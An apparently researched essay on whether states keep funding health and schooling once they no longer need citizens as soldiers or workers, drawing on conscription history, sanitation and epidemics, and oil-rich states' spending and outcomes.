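An army that selects a few volunteers gains little from the health and schooling of everyone else. Most Western countries have had such armies for decades, and most of them spent more on clinics and schools after they stopped conscripting. Spending should have fallen if they had paid for these services mainly to get soldiers. This is only a partial test of whether provision can outlive its original purpose, because the same governments still needed workers and had to win elections.

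### Why armies grew and then shrank

Before the railway, an army's size depended on how much food it could find. Wagons couldn't carry enough for a million men and their horses, so armies lived off the land and had to move on before they had eaten everything. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) argues that railways removed this limit. In 1859, France became the first country to use them heavily in a war. Once trains could bring food and shells, and the telegraph could carry orders, a state could keep millions of men in the field.

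Radar, lasers, satellites and guided missiles later made mass armies less useful, because they let a state destroy targets from far away and a large body of troops is easy to hit. Soviet planners began to worry about this in the late 1970s because their war plan relied on pushing a mass army quickly across Europe.

Onorato and colleagues tested the argument on 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. For each of 443 country-years in which one of these powers was at war, they recorded $M$, the armed forces as a share of the population. Their simplest estimate is

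$$M_{it} = c_i + 0.003\,D^{1789}_t + 0.021\,D^{1859}_t - 0.020\,D^{1970}_t + \varepsilon_{it},$$

where $c_i$ again stands for fixed differences between countries and each $D$ is 0 before the year in its label and 1 from then on. The share in uniform therefore rose by about 2 percent of the population after 1859, and fell by about as much after 1970, when modern cruise missiles appeared. The French Revolution, which many historians credit with inventing the mass army, made almost no difference.

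The evidence that railways enlarged armies is fairly strong. Between 1813 and 1917, the British army grew by 1,231 percent, while the navy, which had no use for trains at sea, grew by a little over 150 percent. The evidence on why armies shrank is weaker. Great powers have fought few wars since 1970, and none on the scale of the world wars. Onorato and colleagues got similar results whether they counted cruise missiles or nuclear weapons, and the link between cruise missiles and smaller armies disappeared when they left out both world wars. So it is hard to tell whether precise weapons made large armies useless or nuclear weapons made large wars too dangerous to fight. If it was mostly nuclear weapons, a long conventional war could bring back the need for soldiers.

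Whatever the reason, the fall was enormous:

| Country | Armed forces at their peak, share of population | Recent share |
|---|---|---|
| France | about 16% (1918) | about 0.3% |
| Germany | about 12% (1943) | about 0.2% |
| United Kingdom | about 10% (1945) | about 0.2% |
| United States | about 9% (1945) | about 0.4% |

These shares are rough because they depend on which borders are used and who counts as a soldier, but no reasonable way of counting would change the overall pattern.

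### Spending after the last call-up

Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960, and the United States, France and Germany followed over the next fifty years. None of the four spends less on its people now:

| Country | End of conscription | Measure | Earlier share of GDP | Recent share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1960 | Public health spending | 2.8% (1955–56) | 8.3% (2022–23) |
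| United States | 1973 | Public social spending | about 13% (1980) | about 20% |
| France | 2001 | Public social spending | just under 25% (1990) | just over 30% (2024) |
| Germany | 2011 | Public social spending | about 26% (2010) | about 28% |

The British figures come from The King's Fund's *Should we be concerned about a forecasted doubling of health care spending?*, and the French figure for 1990 comes from Business Review. Social spending here includes pensions and health care, but the OECD's series leaves out public education, as the economic historian Lindert notes.

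The four countries are not unusual. In 17 countries with long records, public social spending rose from 7.9 percent of GDP in 1960 to 17.9 percent in 2000, according to the OECD's *Social spending*. Across the OECD, it averaged 20 percent in 2019, rose to 23 percent in the first year of the pandemic, and fell to about 20.5 percent by 2022.

Social spending did not grow everywhere, but the exceptions have little to do with armies. The OECD lists six countries where it took no larger a share of GDP in 2018 than in 1990: Canada, Israel, New Zealand, Slovakia, Slovenia and Sweden. Israel had conscription throughout that period, Canada and New Zealand had none, and Sweden ended it in 2010 and brought it back in 2017. The biggest fall was in the Netherlands, which stopped calling up conscripts in the 1990s, but the cause was a 2006 reform that moved basic health insurance to private funds. The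 Dutch still have to buy this insurance, so the money still goes to health care, though it no longer appears in the public accounts.

Countries that kept conscription do not, as a group, spend more on social programs than countries without it. The three highest social spenders in the OECD are Austria and Finland, which conscript, and France, which does not. South Korea and Turkey also conscript but spend far less than France, even though their social spending more than tripled as a share of GDP after 1990.

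### Other reasons to keep spending

Most of the increase in social spending went to people too old for military service. Pensions and health care make up two-thirds of social spending in the OECD, and old people receive all of the pensions and much of the health care. This fits the view that governments were responding to aging voters. It also makes total spending a poor guide to spending on children, which a government would presumably cut first if it no longer needed future soldiers.

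British school spending is a better test for that reason. Public spending on education nearly doubled as a share of GDP, from about 3.4 percent in 1955 to 6.5 percent in 1975, a period that included the last call-up of conscripts. The government clearly had enough reasons to build schools apart from the army's needs, including a large postwar generation of children and industry's demand for technicians and engineers. The need for workers alone could account for much of the increase.

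More recently, between 2007–08 and 2019–20, British health spending grew by about 1 percent of national income and education spending fell by a similar amount, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies. The army was small throughout, so its size can't explain the change, but an older electorate might.

The comparison therefore shows only that provision survived the loss of most of its military purpose in countries where employers still wanted healthy, literate workers and nearly every adult could vote. Provision might have grown even faster if armies had stayed large. We can't rule that out, because nobody can observe the same countries both with and without conscription. Labor-replacing AI would remove the need for both soldiers and workers, which has not yet happened in any Western country.

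A smaller army also helped provision by costing less. British government spending has fluctuated around 40 percent of national income since the mid-1950s, the IFS reports, and the share spent on health and welfare could grow partly because the share spent on defense shrank. Defense spending fell from roughly 7 percent of GDP in the mid-1950s to about 2.5 percent in 2021, a drop that would cover most of the rise in health spending. But a state that replaced soldiers with machines might not save anything, because if its rivals did the same, it could need fewer people and still spend at least as much on weapons as before.

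### Conscription comes back

Several European states now want more soldiers. Lithuania, Sweden, Latvia and Croatia have all brought back conscription since 2015. Germany has about 185,000 soldiers, wants at least 260,000 by 2035 and could return to compulsory service in 2027, according to *Vokietijos parlamentaras* (Lrytas, 2026), a Lithuanian news report. Service was still voluntary in October 2026, but Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that Germany would not manage without conscription in the long run (Церковный, *Германии в будущем не обойтись без возвращения к воинской повинности*). Merz was confident that most young people would be willing to serve. *Dramatično se povećava broj mladih Nijemaca koji ne žele u vojsku* (Mandir, 2026), published the same month, described a sharp rise in the number of young Germans who are unwilling to serve.

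Even 260,000 soldiers would be only about 0.3 percent of Germany's population, so Germany is not returning to a mass army. The German case matters more because it shows that a state's need for soldiers can change faster than the state can raise and educate them. A child who started school at six in 2011, the year Germany gave up conscription, turned 21 in 2026. If the government had concluded in 2011 that it no longer needed fit and literate young men, and had stopped paying to raise them, it would be discovering the mistake now and could not correct it quickly.

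Ukraine is much closer to the old pattern. In January 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky said its armed forces numbered 880,000, nearly 3 percent of the roughly 30 million people then living in government-held territory. France mobilized about the same share in 1812. Ukraine lowered the minimum age for mobilization from 27 to 25 in 2024 and then resisted American pressure to lower it to 18, partly because it has so few people in their early twenties.

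All this happened in a war in which both sides use millions of drones. Drones have made it very dangerous to gather troops in one place, as Onorato and colleagues would expect, but holding a front of about 1,000 kilometers still takes a great many people to sit in the trenches, launch and repair the drones, drive the supplies and replace the wounded.

### Weapons without soldiers

The United States is reorganizing its forces around weapons that need fewer people at the front. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. Its planners aim to have it operating by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They want large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons that cost an enemy more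 to destroy than they cost to buy. Each service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Army is also creating a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*).

These are plans for a new command that Congress has yet to authorize, and they don't show that the Pentagon expects to need fewer people overall. One of the earliest deadlines Vincent lists is December 4, 2026, by which the planners must give the services directions on career fields in robotics. For now, autonomous weapons seem to be shifting the military's demand from many infantrymen to a smaller number of technicians.

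New weapons can increase a state's interest in its people as well as reduce it. Hegseth's team calls its program to replace soldiers with machines Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army. But the longbow took years of practice, so it made English kings more dependent on ordinary men, and in 1363 Edward III ordered them to practice archery on holidays.

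### When the military motive would disappear

An army can lose its interest in mass provision long before it stops needing soldiers. Take the village school that costs 10,000 coins per child. If the army will eventually enlist a fraction $m$ of the children, and the school has no other use, each schooled soldier costs

$$\frac{10{,}000}{m}$$

coins. When the army takes one child in two, that is 20,000 coins. The American services recruit about 150,000 people a year, and about 4 million Americans turn 18, so $m$ is a little under 4 percent and each soldier costs about 270,000 coins. If autonomous weapons cut recruitment by nine-tenths, the cost would be 2.7 million. Well before that point, it would be cheaper to test children at the age of 12 and pay only for the promising ones.

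This calculation assumes that the state knows how many soldiers it will need. Germany's experience suggests that it doesn't, and a healthy, literate population is insurance against a war that nobody planned for. The military motive would disappear completely only if governments were confident, some 15 years ahead, that they would never again need large numbers of people, even if an enemy jammed their drones or bombed their drone factories. Machines would also have to do the repairs, the driving and the factory work. AI that could do nearly all paid work could presumably do these jobs too, so it would remove much of the military motive along with the labor motive.

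Governments might need civilians' loyalty for longer than they need large armies. Alesina and colleagues argue that elites provided public services so that people would be willing to endure a war as well as fight in it. Civilians can hide enemy agents, cooperate with an occupier or press their government to surrender. A government that feared this would have some reason to provide services that civilians would not want to lose under foreign rule. That reason would be weaker if machines did the fighting and the factory work, because an unwilling population would then find it much harder to make the government lose the war.

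## Disease that spreads from poor to rich

Ministers can catch cholera from citizens even if the state doesn't need those citizens as workers or soldiers. In April 1832 the French prime minister, Casimir Perier, visited cholera patients in a Paris hospital. He fell ill within days and died in May. Employers profit from treating hookworm only if the patients go back to work, but a sewer protects the rich even if the people connected to it have no jobs. However, the rich will pay for the sewer only if they have no cheaper way to avoid infection.

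### Three ways to deal with cholera

In this invented example, a city has 1,000 rich households and many more poor ones. If the rich do nothing, they can expect cholera to cost them 10 million coins over a generation. Water pipes and sewers for the whole city would cost 6 million and prevent 90 percent of that loss. The rich could instead move to a hill outside the city and dig their own wells for 5 million, but this would prevent only 60 percent of the loss, because their cooks and maids go home to the poor districts every night.

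The table adds what the rich spend to what they still lose, in millions of coins:

| | Do nothing | Serve everyone | Isolate themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servants live in the poor districts | 10 | 6 + 1 = 7 | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| Machines replace the servants, so isolation prevents 90 percent | 10 | 6 + 1 = 7 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| Servants remain, but a new treatment halves the danger | 5 | 6 + 0.5 = 6.5 | 5 + 2 = 7 |

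The rich pay for everyone only in the first case. In general, they do so when

$$S + (1-a)D < \min\{\,D,\; I + (1-b)D\,\},$$

where $D$ is their expected loss, $S$ and $I$ are the costs of serving everyone and of isolation, and $a$ and $b$ are the fractions of the loss that each prevents. What the poor produce appears nowhere in it, except that isolation costs more if the rich need people to come into their homes.

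Even in the first case, the rich might fail to build the pipes. Each household's share of the cost is 6,000 coins and its share of the benefit is 9,000. But a household that pays alone funds only a thousandth of the system and gets about 9 coins' worth of protection. If it instead spends 5,000 coins on a house on the hill, it gets 6,000 coins' worth of protection whatever its neighbors do. So without a government that can make all of them pay, the rich may isolate themselves even though serving everyone would leave them better off.

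### When elites accept public provision

The best-known account of why elites came to accept public welfare centers on this collective action problem. In *Zorg en de staat*, the Dutch sociologist de Swaan (1989) argues that poverty, sickness and ignorance among the poor also harmed the rich, but that no rich person could prevent this alone. Each could hope to benefit from the others' efforts, so often no one acted. Parishes, then cities and finally states overcame this with collective arrangements that became increasingly hard to opt out of.

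*Elite Perceptions of the Poor*, a later work by De Swaan, Manor and colleagues (2000), lists three beliefs that make elites likely to act. Elites have to see that the condition of the poor affects them, accept some responsibility for it, and think that something can be done about it.

Cholera made the first belief hard to avoid. According to de Swaan, the epidemic of 1832 killed about 18,000 people in England and about as many in Paris alone. The third belief took longer to form. Cities swept their streets and emptied their worst slums during the epidemics of 1832 and 1849, but each time, once the danger had passed, they let the emergency measures lapse and dissolved or weakened their health boards.

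A mistaken theory of disease helped to change this. Around 1850 most medical experts thought that cholera came from miasma, the bad air given off by filth and standing water. A smaller group thought, more accurately, that it came from living organisms that passed from person to person. But as de Swaan explains, this theory mainly gave people a reason to avoid the sick and quarantine ships. If filth was the cause, the whole city needed cleaning, and engineers could say how to do it. The miasma theory therefore led to much more provision than the more accurate theory would have.

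De Swaan finds that fear of epidemics supplied many of the arguments for reform, but private demand for comfort set the pace at which cities built their pipe networks. Pipes went first to new, prosperous districts, whose residents wanted water closets and could pay for them. The older, poorer districts usually came last. By then the mains ran nearby, so connecting these districts cost little, and officials had statistics showing how many lives clean water saved. Reformers got subsidies for the last unhealthy districts only at that stage. Fear of infection seems to have persuaded taxpayers mainly when acting on it had become cheap.

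### Sewers in Paris

Bringing water to everyone in Paris took more than a century, according to *Paris au-delà du paradigme haussmannien* (Bocquet, Chatzis and Sander, 2014). Sewers for household waste came later. *Sewers’ diffusion and the decline of mortality* (Kesztenbaum and Rosenthal, 2016) follows the city's 80 neighborhoods from 1880 to the First World War. In 1880, about two-thirds of buildings had piped water and everyone else could use free public taps, but no building had a direct connection to the sewers. By 1913, 68 percent had one.

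Landlords had to pay for these connections, so rich neighborhoods got them first. In 1894, two years after another outbreak of cholera, a law ordered landlords to connect their buildings within three years and pay an annual charge. Many fought or ignored the law, so almost a third of buildings still had no connection two decades later. Landlords resisted in other countries too, including England, where their opponents called them the "dirty party". Some city dwellers also objected because they could sell the contents of their cesspits to farmers, but would have to pay for a sewer to take the waste away.

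The sewers saved many lives. Kesztenbaum and Rosenthal (2014), in *Income versus Sanitation; Mortality Decline in Paris, 1880-1914*, an earlier version of the study, estimated that a neighborhood gained about two years of life expectancy when its connection rate rose by one standard deviation, about as much as it gained from a one-standard-deviation rise in income. They controlled for income, measured by rents, because rich neighborhoods would have been healthier even without sewers. The true benefit was probably larger, since the data leave out babies under one year old, who gain the most from sanitation. Many Parisians sent their newborns to wet nurses outside the city, so nobody can calculate infant mortality by neighborhood. Sewers were not the only cause of the improvement, and *Paris*, an article in the population-science magazine N-IUSSP, treats the decline of tuberculosis as central.

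Paris is weaker evidence for the contagion motive than it first appears. Mortality fell faster in rich neighborhoods than in poor ones, although most of the buildings without sewers were in the poor ones, so the rich could apparently buy much of the protection for themselves. If they had needed sewers in the poor east of the city to stay healthy, they would have had more reason to pay for them. But the city had already brought clean spring water to most homes, which may have removed the worst danger that the poor posed to the rich.

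### Pipes for Black neighborhoods

In the American South around 1900, white officials denied Black residents many public services but still gave many of them water and sewers. Troesken (2004), in *Water, Race, and Disease*, argues that they did so to protect white people. Typhoid spreads through water contaminated by human waste, so keeping it out of white neighborhoods required laying pipes in Black ones too. Excluding Black households would also have saved little money. In 1890 the average Black city dweller lived in a ward that was only 20 percent Black, and a water main for white houses often ran past Black ones.

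Troesken tested this with typhoid deaths in 33 cities between 1890 and 1920. When cities began filtering their water, the Black death rate fell by 53 percent. Filtration mainly helps people who drink the water, so this suggests that cities had not excluded Black households from the supply. The white rate fell by 16 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. The difference may be partly because more white families could already afford bottled water.

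Typhoid caused only a small share of deaths, so Anderson, Charles and colleagues (2021), in *Water purification efforts and the black-white infant mortality gap, 1906–1938*, repeated the analysis using infant deaths in 17 large cities. Filtration reduced infant mortality among both Black and white families but did not clearly narrow the gap between them. Adding chlorine reduced Black infant mortality by 9 percent and had no visible effect on white infant mortality.

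Using data that included 14 towns in North Carolina, Troesken (2001) found in *Race, Disease, and the Provision of Water in American Cities, 1889–1921* that public ownership of waterworks cut disease rates sharply among Black residents but only slightly among white residents. This fits de Swaan's account, because a private company earns nothing by preventing typhoid among people who are not its customers, while a city government has to deal with the epidemic.

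Beach, Parman and Saavedra (2018), in *Segregation and the Initial Provision of Water in the United States*, asked what happened where Black and white families did not live on the same streets. In their model, a city government values a white household's access to water at $\alpha$ and a Black household's at $1-\alpha$, with $\alpha$ above one half. If $g$ is the Black share of a neighborhood and $c$ is the cost of laying a main there, measured in the same units, the neighborhood gets water when

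$$\alpha(1-g) + (1-\alpha)g > c.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.8, $c$ is 0.4 and 40 percent of residents are Black. If an evenly mixed city has a pumping station, every neighborhood gets water, because each is worth 0.56 to the government. If a completely segregated city has one, white neighborhoods are worth 0.8 and get water, while Black neighborhoods are worth 0.2 and don't. Before subtracting the cost of the station, the gain is 0.24 in the segregated city (0.4 on each of the 60 percent of neighborhoods it serves) and 0.16 in the mixed city. If the station costs 0.2, only the segregated city builds one.

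The data fit this prediction fairly well. Beach and colleagues measured segregation in 1,754 cities and towns by how often Black households had white next-door neighbors in the 1880 census. The more segregated places built waterworks earlier, though the difference was clear only among the larger ones. In their later comparison of 72 cities, most of them among the country's largest, the more segregated half had built waterworks 13.4 years earlier, after allowing for region, population and the Black share of residents. Yet the typhoid death rate in the more segregated half was about twice as high as in the other half. It first fell below 1 per 1,000 residents in 1912, compared with 1897 in the less segregated cities. In 1940, 81 percent of households in the more segregated cities had a flush toilet, compared with 90 percent in the less segregated ones.

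(The death rates themselves look too high. A table that Beach and colleagues reproduce in a set of slides attributes only 2.4 percent of deaths in major cities in 1900 to typhoid, which would be about 0.5 per 1,000 residents. The comparison still holds if the error is similar in both groups of cities.)

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly cover different periods. Most cities built their first waterworks before they could remove germs from water, and wanted them mainly for convenience. A government that provides convenience to its voters has no selfish reason to include anyone else. Troesken mostly studied the following decades, when cities were trying to stop typhoid. He also found that cities excluded Black residents where it was easy to do so. Memphis began building sewers in 1880, two years after a terrible yellow fever epidemic. About 93 percent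 of residents outside the mostly Black district of Chelsea soon had access, whatever their race, but Chelsea did not get sewers until the 1890s. In Savannah, which was more segregated, 88 percent of white households had access to sewers, compared with 59 percent of Black households.

Neither study can fully separate fear of infection from the low cost of connecting one more house on the same street. Segregated cities probably also had more hostile governments, which might have excluded Black residents wherever they lived. Exclusion was not universal, either. In 1880, Black households in Brooklyn, Chicago, Manhattan and Philadelphia were at least as likely as white ones to live on a street with a water main, though those in Baltimore and Boston were less likely. But the typhoid figures suggest that many white governments accepted more disease among their own voters for years rather than pay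 for pipes in Black neighborhoods.

### Moving away from the sick

British officials in Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone, chose to try to avoid malaria by living apart from Africans. Around 1900, researchers in West Africa had found malaria parasites in the blood of many African children, including children who seemed well. The mosquitoes that carry malaria bite mostly at night, so some British scientists advised Europeans to sleep well away from Africans. Ronald Ross, who had shown that mosquitoes transmit the disease, preferred to drain the pools where they bred, which would have protected everybody. In 1904 the colonial government opened Hill Station, a suburb for Europeans on the heights above the town. A small railway took officials down to their offices in the morning and back up before dark.

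The British needed African labor in Sierra Leone, but they still did not choose the policy that would also have protected Africans. Even wealthy or educated Africans, such as Freetown's doctors and lawyers, could not live on the hill. It is hard to know how well the move worked, because more Europeans were also using quinine and mosquito nets.

When cholera reached northeastern Brazil in 1993, wealthy families tried to isolate themselves without moving away. *Elites, Poverty, and Development* (Hossain and Moore, 1999) quotes an account of these families treating their private wells, keeping their children away from poorer playmates, and quietly dismissing maids, cooks and nannies who lived in infected districts.

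Isolation can also make the rich forget that they are at risk. Hossain and Moore report on interviews in 1997 and 1998 with about 100 members of the national elite in each of Bangladesh and South Africa. Hardly any of the Bangladeshis feared catching diseases from the poor, and when asked about tuberculosis and bad living conditions, they attributed the disease to smoking. The question surprised most of the South Africans. Both groups also trusted private medicine to look after them. Inequality may make this worse. Anbarci's *From Cholera Outbreaks to Pandemics* presents a model in which richer and more equal countries do more to provide clean water, perhaps because fewer people can pay to avoid the problem.

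When Covid-19 spread among Singapore's migrant workers in April 2020, the government both isolated them and provided for them. About 320,000 of them lived in dormitories, often with a dozen or more to a room. The government confined them there and kept them under tight restrictions long after the rest of the city had reopened. It also tested and treated them, brought them meals, moved some into empty apartments and planned less crowded dormitories. By December, tests showed that 47 percent of the dormitory residents had been infected, while infection elsewhere in Singapore was rare. Very few of the workers died, partly because most were young. Singapore relied on these men to build its housing and railways, so the case does not show how it would have treated people whose work it did not need.

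### What fear of infection pays for

Fear of infection is a reason to pay for clean water, sewers, vaccines, testing, and treatment that stops patients from infecting others, such as a full course of antibiotics for tuberculosis. It is no reason to pay for bowel cancer surgery, because bowel cancer isn't infectious. It might justify paying for a vaccine against HPV, the sexually transmitted virus that causes most cervical cancer, but not for treating the cancer in women who missed the vaccine. In the village from the first section, it would justify paying the nurse to vaccinate children and report outbreaks, but not to set broken arms. It would justify almost no spending on the school beyond some hygiene lessons, especially since measles spreads easily in crowded classrooms.

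It may not even pay for vaccinating everyone. If each infected person would infect $R$ others in a population without immunity, an outbreak cannot keep growing once a fraction

$$1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

of the population is immune. For measles, with $R$ around 15, that is about 93 percent, so an elite that relied on this protection would have to vaccinate nearly everyone. For a disease with an $R$ of 2, half would be enough, and the elite could leave out the villages that are hardest to reach. If the vaccine protected each person perfectly, the elite would need doses only for itself.

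During the Covid-19 pandemic, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Scientists had warned that new variants could emerge anywhere the virus was spreading, but these countries still vaccinated their own people first, in many cases with a third dose.

Of all public health work, an isolated elite would have most reason to keep outbreak surveillance, because it would need to know when to keep outsiders out. In November 2021, scientists in southern Africa identified the Omicron variant and promptly told the world. Within days, many rich countries banned travelers from the region. The bans didn't work, since the variant was already spreading in Europe and North America. Airborne germs are much harder to keep out than cholera, which a household can largely avoid with its own clean water. An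 elite therefore has most reason to protect the poor from diseases that spread easily and that neither isolation nor its own vaccines can stop.

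## What oil-rich states spend on health and schooling, and what it achieves

Outside the oil states, governments that feared epidemics, revolts or foreign armies nearly always needed their citizens' labor too, so it is hard to tell how much health care and schooling they would have provided without that need. Oil-rich states come closest to a test case. In Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, oil and gas pay for most of the government's budget, and foreigners do most of the work. In Qatar and the Emirates, only about one resident in ten is a citizen. If states paid for schools and clinics mainly because they needed their citizens' labor, these governments would have little reason to provide much for their citizens.

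Oil states are an imperfect test of whether governments would provide for citizens whose labor they didn't need, because oil runs out or loses its value. A ruler who expects this may school children because the economy will need their labor in, say, 30 years. Larger oil states such as Nigeria and Iran also have tens of millions of working citizens whom the government would like to tax. So generous provision in an oil state doesn't prove that a government would provide as much if it never expected to need workers again. Poor provision isn't conclusive either, since many oil states were poor or at war before they had any oil money.

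### A smaller share can be more money

States that depend on natural resources tend to spend a smaller share of GDP on health. *Extending the concept of the resource curse* (Cockx and Francken, 2014) used data on countries around the world from 1995 to 2009 and compared each country with itself over time, controlling for income, foreign aid and the proportion of elderly people. When natural resources made up ten percentage points more of a country's wealth, roughly the gap between Bolivia and Kuwait, public health spending was lower by 0.1 to 0.2 percent of GDP. This is a modest difference, since the world average was 3.7 percent. The gap in resource wealth between Norway and Kuwait is much wider, and would correspond to a difference of 0.5 to 1.1 percent of GDP.

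Their measure of natural resources includes cropland, pasture and forest as well as oil. By this measure, natural resources make up as much as 90 percent of Chad's wealth, although Chad has less natural wealth per person than most countries. Farming and herding take a lot of labor, so a result that groups Chad with oil producers like Kuwait applies only loosely to rentier states.

A falling share of GDP can also hide rising spending. Suppose a country's GDP is 1,000 coins per person and its government spends 5 percent, or 50 coins, on schools. Oil then raises GDP to 3,000 coins per person, and the government spends 3 percent, or 90 coins. The share has fallen by two-fifths, but spending has nearly doubled. Something similar happened in Norway, where health spending fell from about 11 percent of GDP in 2020 to about 8 percent in 2022 because soaring gas prices had raised GDP.

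African oil states show the same pattern. The World Bank economists de la Brière, Filmer and colleagues (2017), in *From Mines and Wells to Well-Built Minds*, give average public spending in sub-Saharan Africa between 2000 and 2013, in 2005 dollars:

| | Countries without major resources | Oil-rich countries |
|---|---|---|
| Education, per person | $49 | $69 |
| Education, share of GDP | 5.0% | 2.9% |
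| Health, per person | $29 | $50 |
| Health, share of GDP | 3.0% | 1.7% |

Which measure is better depends on what the state is buying. If teachers' pay tripled along with GDP in the invented country, 90 coins would hire fewer teachers than 50 coins did before, so the falling share would be more informative. Vaccines and textbooks cost about the same everywhere, so for those the amount per person matters more.

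Oil wealth may affect education budgets differently from health budgets. Farzanegan and Thum, in *Oil dependency and quality of education*, studied more than 70 countries from 1995 to 2015 and found that higher oil rents were associated with more government spending on primary and secondary schools, but with worse education quality in the long run. The spending result conflicts with the idea that governments with oil money stop paying for schools, though the quality result suggests that pupils may benefit little from the spending.

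### Oil wealth and school enrollment

Findings on whether oil keeps children out of school depend largely on how researchers measure resource wealth. In 2001 the economist Thorvaldur Gylfason reported that countries with a larger share of their wealth in natural resources enrolled fewer children in secondary school, gave girls fewer years of schooling and spent less of their income on education. In 2006 Jean-Philippe Stijns measured mineral wealth per person instead and found that countries with more of it tended to have more schooling.

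Natural wealth per person and natural wealth as a share of total wealth can rank countries in nearly opposite order. Norway, Australia and Canada have some of the largest natural reserves per person in the world, but these make up less than a tenth of their wealth because they have so much other wealth. A high natural share is partly a sign that a country has few factories, banks or skilled workers. A country that schools its people well will probably develop other industries, which will lower its natural share. So Gylfason's correlation could arise even if resources did no harm to schools.

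Measuring resource income as a share of GDP causes the same problem, because anything else that makes a country richer also makes it look less dependent on resources. This affects the charts in *Do resource rich economies have better or worse human development outcomes?*, from the United Nations research institute UNU-WIDER. The charts show a weak negative correlation between resource rents and both schooling and health, but the differences between countries with similar rents are far larger than the average effect. Chad and Malaysia got about the same share of GDP from resources, but secondary enrollment was about 20 percent in Chad and over 70 percent in Malaysia.

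### The same country without oil

The main statistical dispute is about whether to control for GDP. Suppose that, among countries without oil, secondary enrollment is 60 percent where income is 5,000 coins per person and 90 percent where it is 20,000. A country with 5,000 coins per person then finds oil, and its income rises to 20,000 coins and its enrollment to 75 percent. A study that controls for GDP would compare it with oil-free countries at 20,000 coins and find its enrollment 15 points lower, even though enrollment rose by 15 points after the country found oil.

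Compared with itself without oil, this country has gained 15 points. A regression that controls for GDP will instead compare it with countries that reached 20,000 coins through industry, where enrollment is 90 percent. It will report that oil *lowers* enrollment by 15 points. Both figures are correct, and they are related by

$$\text{total effect of oil} = c + b\,g,$$

where $c$ is the effect at a given income, $b$ is the gain from each doubling of income, and $g$ is the number of doublings that oil brings. Here that is $-15 + 15 \times 2 = 15$. A study that reports only $c$ leaves out whatever oil does for people by making the country richer.

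The total effect is clearly the right measure for judging whether oil has harmed a country's children, but less clearly for judging whether governments provide more when they need workers. The second question is about two governments with the same money, one getting it from workers and the other from oil wells, so comparing countries at equal income comes closer to answering it. But the industrial country probably became rich partly because it had schooled its people, and it may have spent a century building schools and training teachers, while oil can quadruple a country's income in a decade. Some of the 15-point shortfall would therefore appear even if the oil state's rulers cared just as much about schools.

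Oil seems to make countries richer. Brückner, Bou Habib and Lokanc (2023), in *Natural Resources, State Ownership, and Economic Development*, found that countries with 1 percent more resource income per person had a GDP per person about 0.1 percent higher in the long run. But an increase of one standard deviation in resource income per person raised a country's score on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, by only about 0.01 standard deviations. Since income is part of the index, any average gain in schooling or health must have been very small.

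Research on health alone is more encouraging. In 2013 the economists Anca Cotet and Kevin Tsui used data on oil reserves and discoveries, which depend less on how a country is governed than oil exports do. They found little sign that oil slowed economic growth, and larger improvements in infant mortality and life expectancy in countries with more oil. Health can improve even if Cockx and Francken are right that resource-rich states spend a smaller share of GDP on it. They estimate that 10 percent more natural wealth per person goes with health spending that is lower by 0.04 to 0.05 percent of GDP, so a doubling would go with a drop of about 0.3 percent of GDP. A country that started from the world average of 3.7 percent would still spend more on each person's health if the doubling raised its GDP by more than about a tenth. Families with higher incomes can also buy more food and medicine.

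### Oil-rich countries in Africa

Sub-Saharan Africa has the worst record. Average income in its oil-rich countries was $4,528 per person in 2013, compared with $1,683 in countries without major resources. But de la Brière and colleagues found that children in the oil-rich countries fared worse than expected at that income. Rates of school attendance and sixth-grade completion were at least 7 percentage points lower than in countries without major resources, and 15 to 20 points lower among the poorest fifth of children. Infant mortality was 30 percent higher.

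These comparisons are all at equal income, so they don't show that Angola's children would have been better off without oil, but they do show that a great deal of money went to something other than children. The clearest sign is that the share of infants who had received all their vaccines was more than 30 percentage points lower than income would predict. Vaccines are among the cheapest things a health service provides, and a government with oil revenue could have paid for them. Something else must have been missing, such as working clinics, peace in the countryside or interest among officials in the capital.

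Resource-rich African countries that spent more on schools did not get more children through sixth grade, and those that spent more on health did not have lower infant mortality. De la Brière and colleagues attribute this mainly to the way governments handle resource money. Citizens watch it less closely than they watch taxes, and it can arrive in larger amounts than a weak administration can use. It can also disappear when prices fall, so a ministry that hires nurses in a boom may later be unable to pay them. War adds to these problems in countries such as Angola, whose civil war lasted until 2002.

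Politics probably also matters. In Cockx and Francken's data, governments spent more on health when courts or legislatures limited the ruler's power, and less when growth was unstable. When they accounted for both factors, the link between natural wealth and low health spending shrank and was no longer statistically significant in the full sample, though a separate calculation attributed only about 12 percent of the link to the two factors together. They report that in Angola the rich have highly subsidized private health care while the rural poor lack even basic treatment. That arrangement seems more likely to come from a government trying to keep a small group of supporters happy than from one that pays for care only to get more work done.

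Outside Africa, sixth-grade completion was higher in resource-rich countries than in others at the same income level. Oil revenue alone therefore can't explain why so many African children were out of school.

### What pupils learn in the Gulf

Nearly all children in the Gulf go to school, but their learning is weak. The table below uses PISA, an OECD test of 15-year-olds, to compare three Gulf states with countries that have roughly similar income per person. The scores come from *Mean scores of participating education systems in PISA 2025*, a table from Singapore's Ministry of Education, and the trends come from the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. Life expectancies are United Nations estimates for 2023, rounded to whole years.

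| | Reading | Mathematics | Science | Science, change per decade | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 418 | 416 | 434 | +19 | 82 |
| Norway | 453 | 452 | 470 | −29 | 83 |
| Singapore | 535 | 563 | 560 | +7 | 84 |
| United Arab Emirates | 433 | 453 | 458 | +18 | 83 |
| United Kingdom | 494 | 488 | 511 | 0 | 81 |
| Saudi Arabia | 387 | 390 | 413 | +37 | 79 |
| Spain | 451 | 457 | 477 | −15 | 84 |

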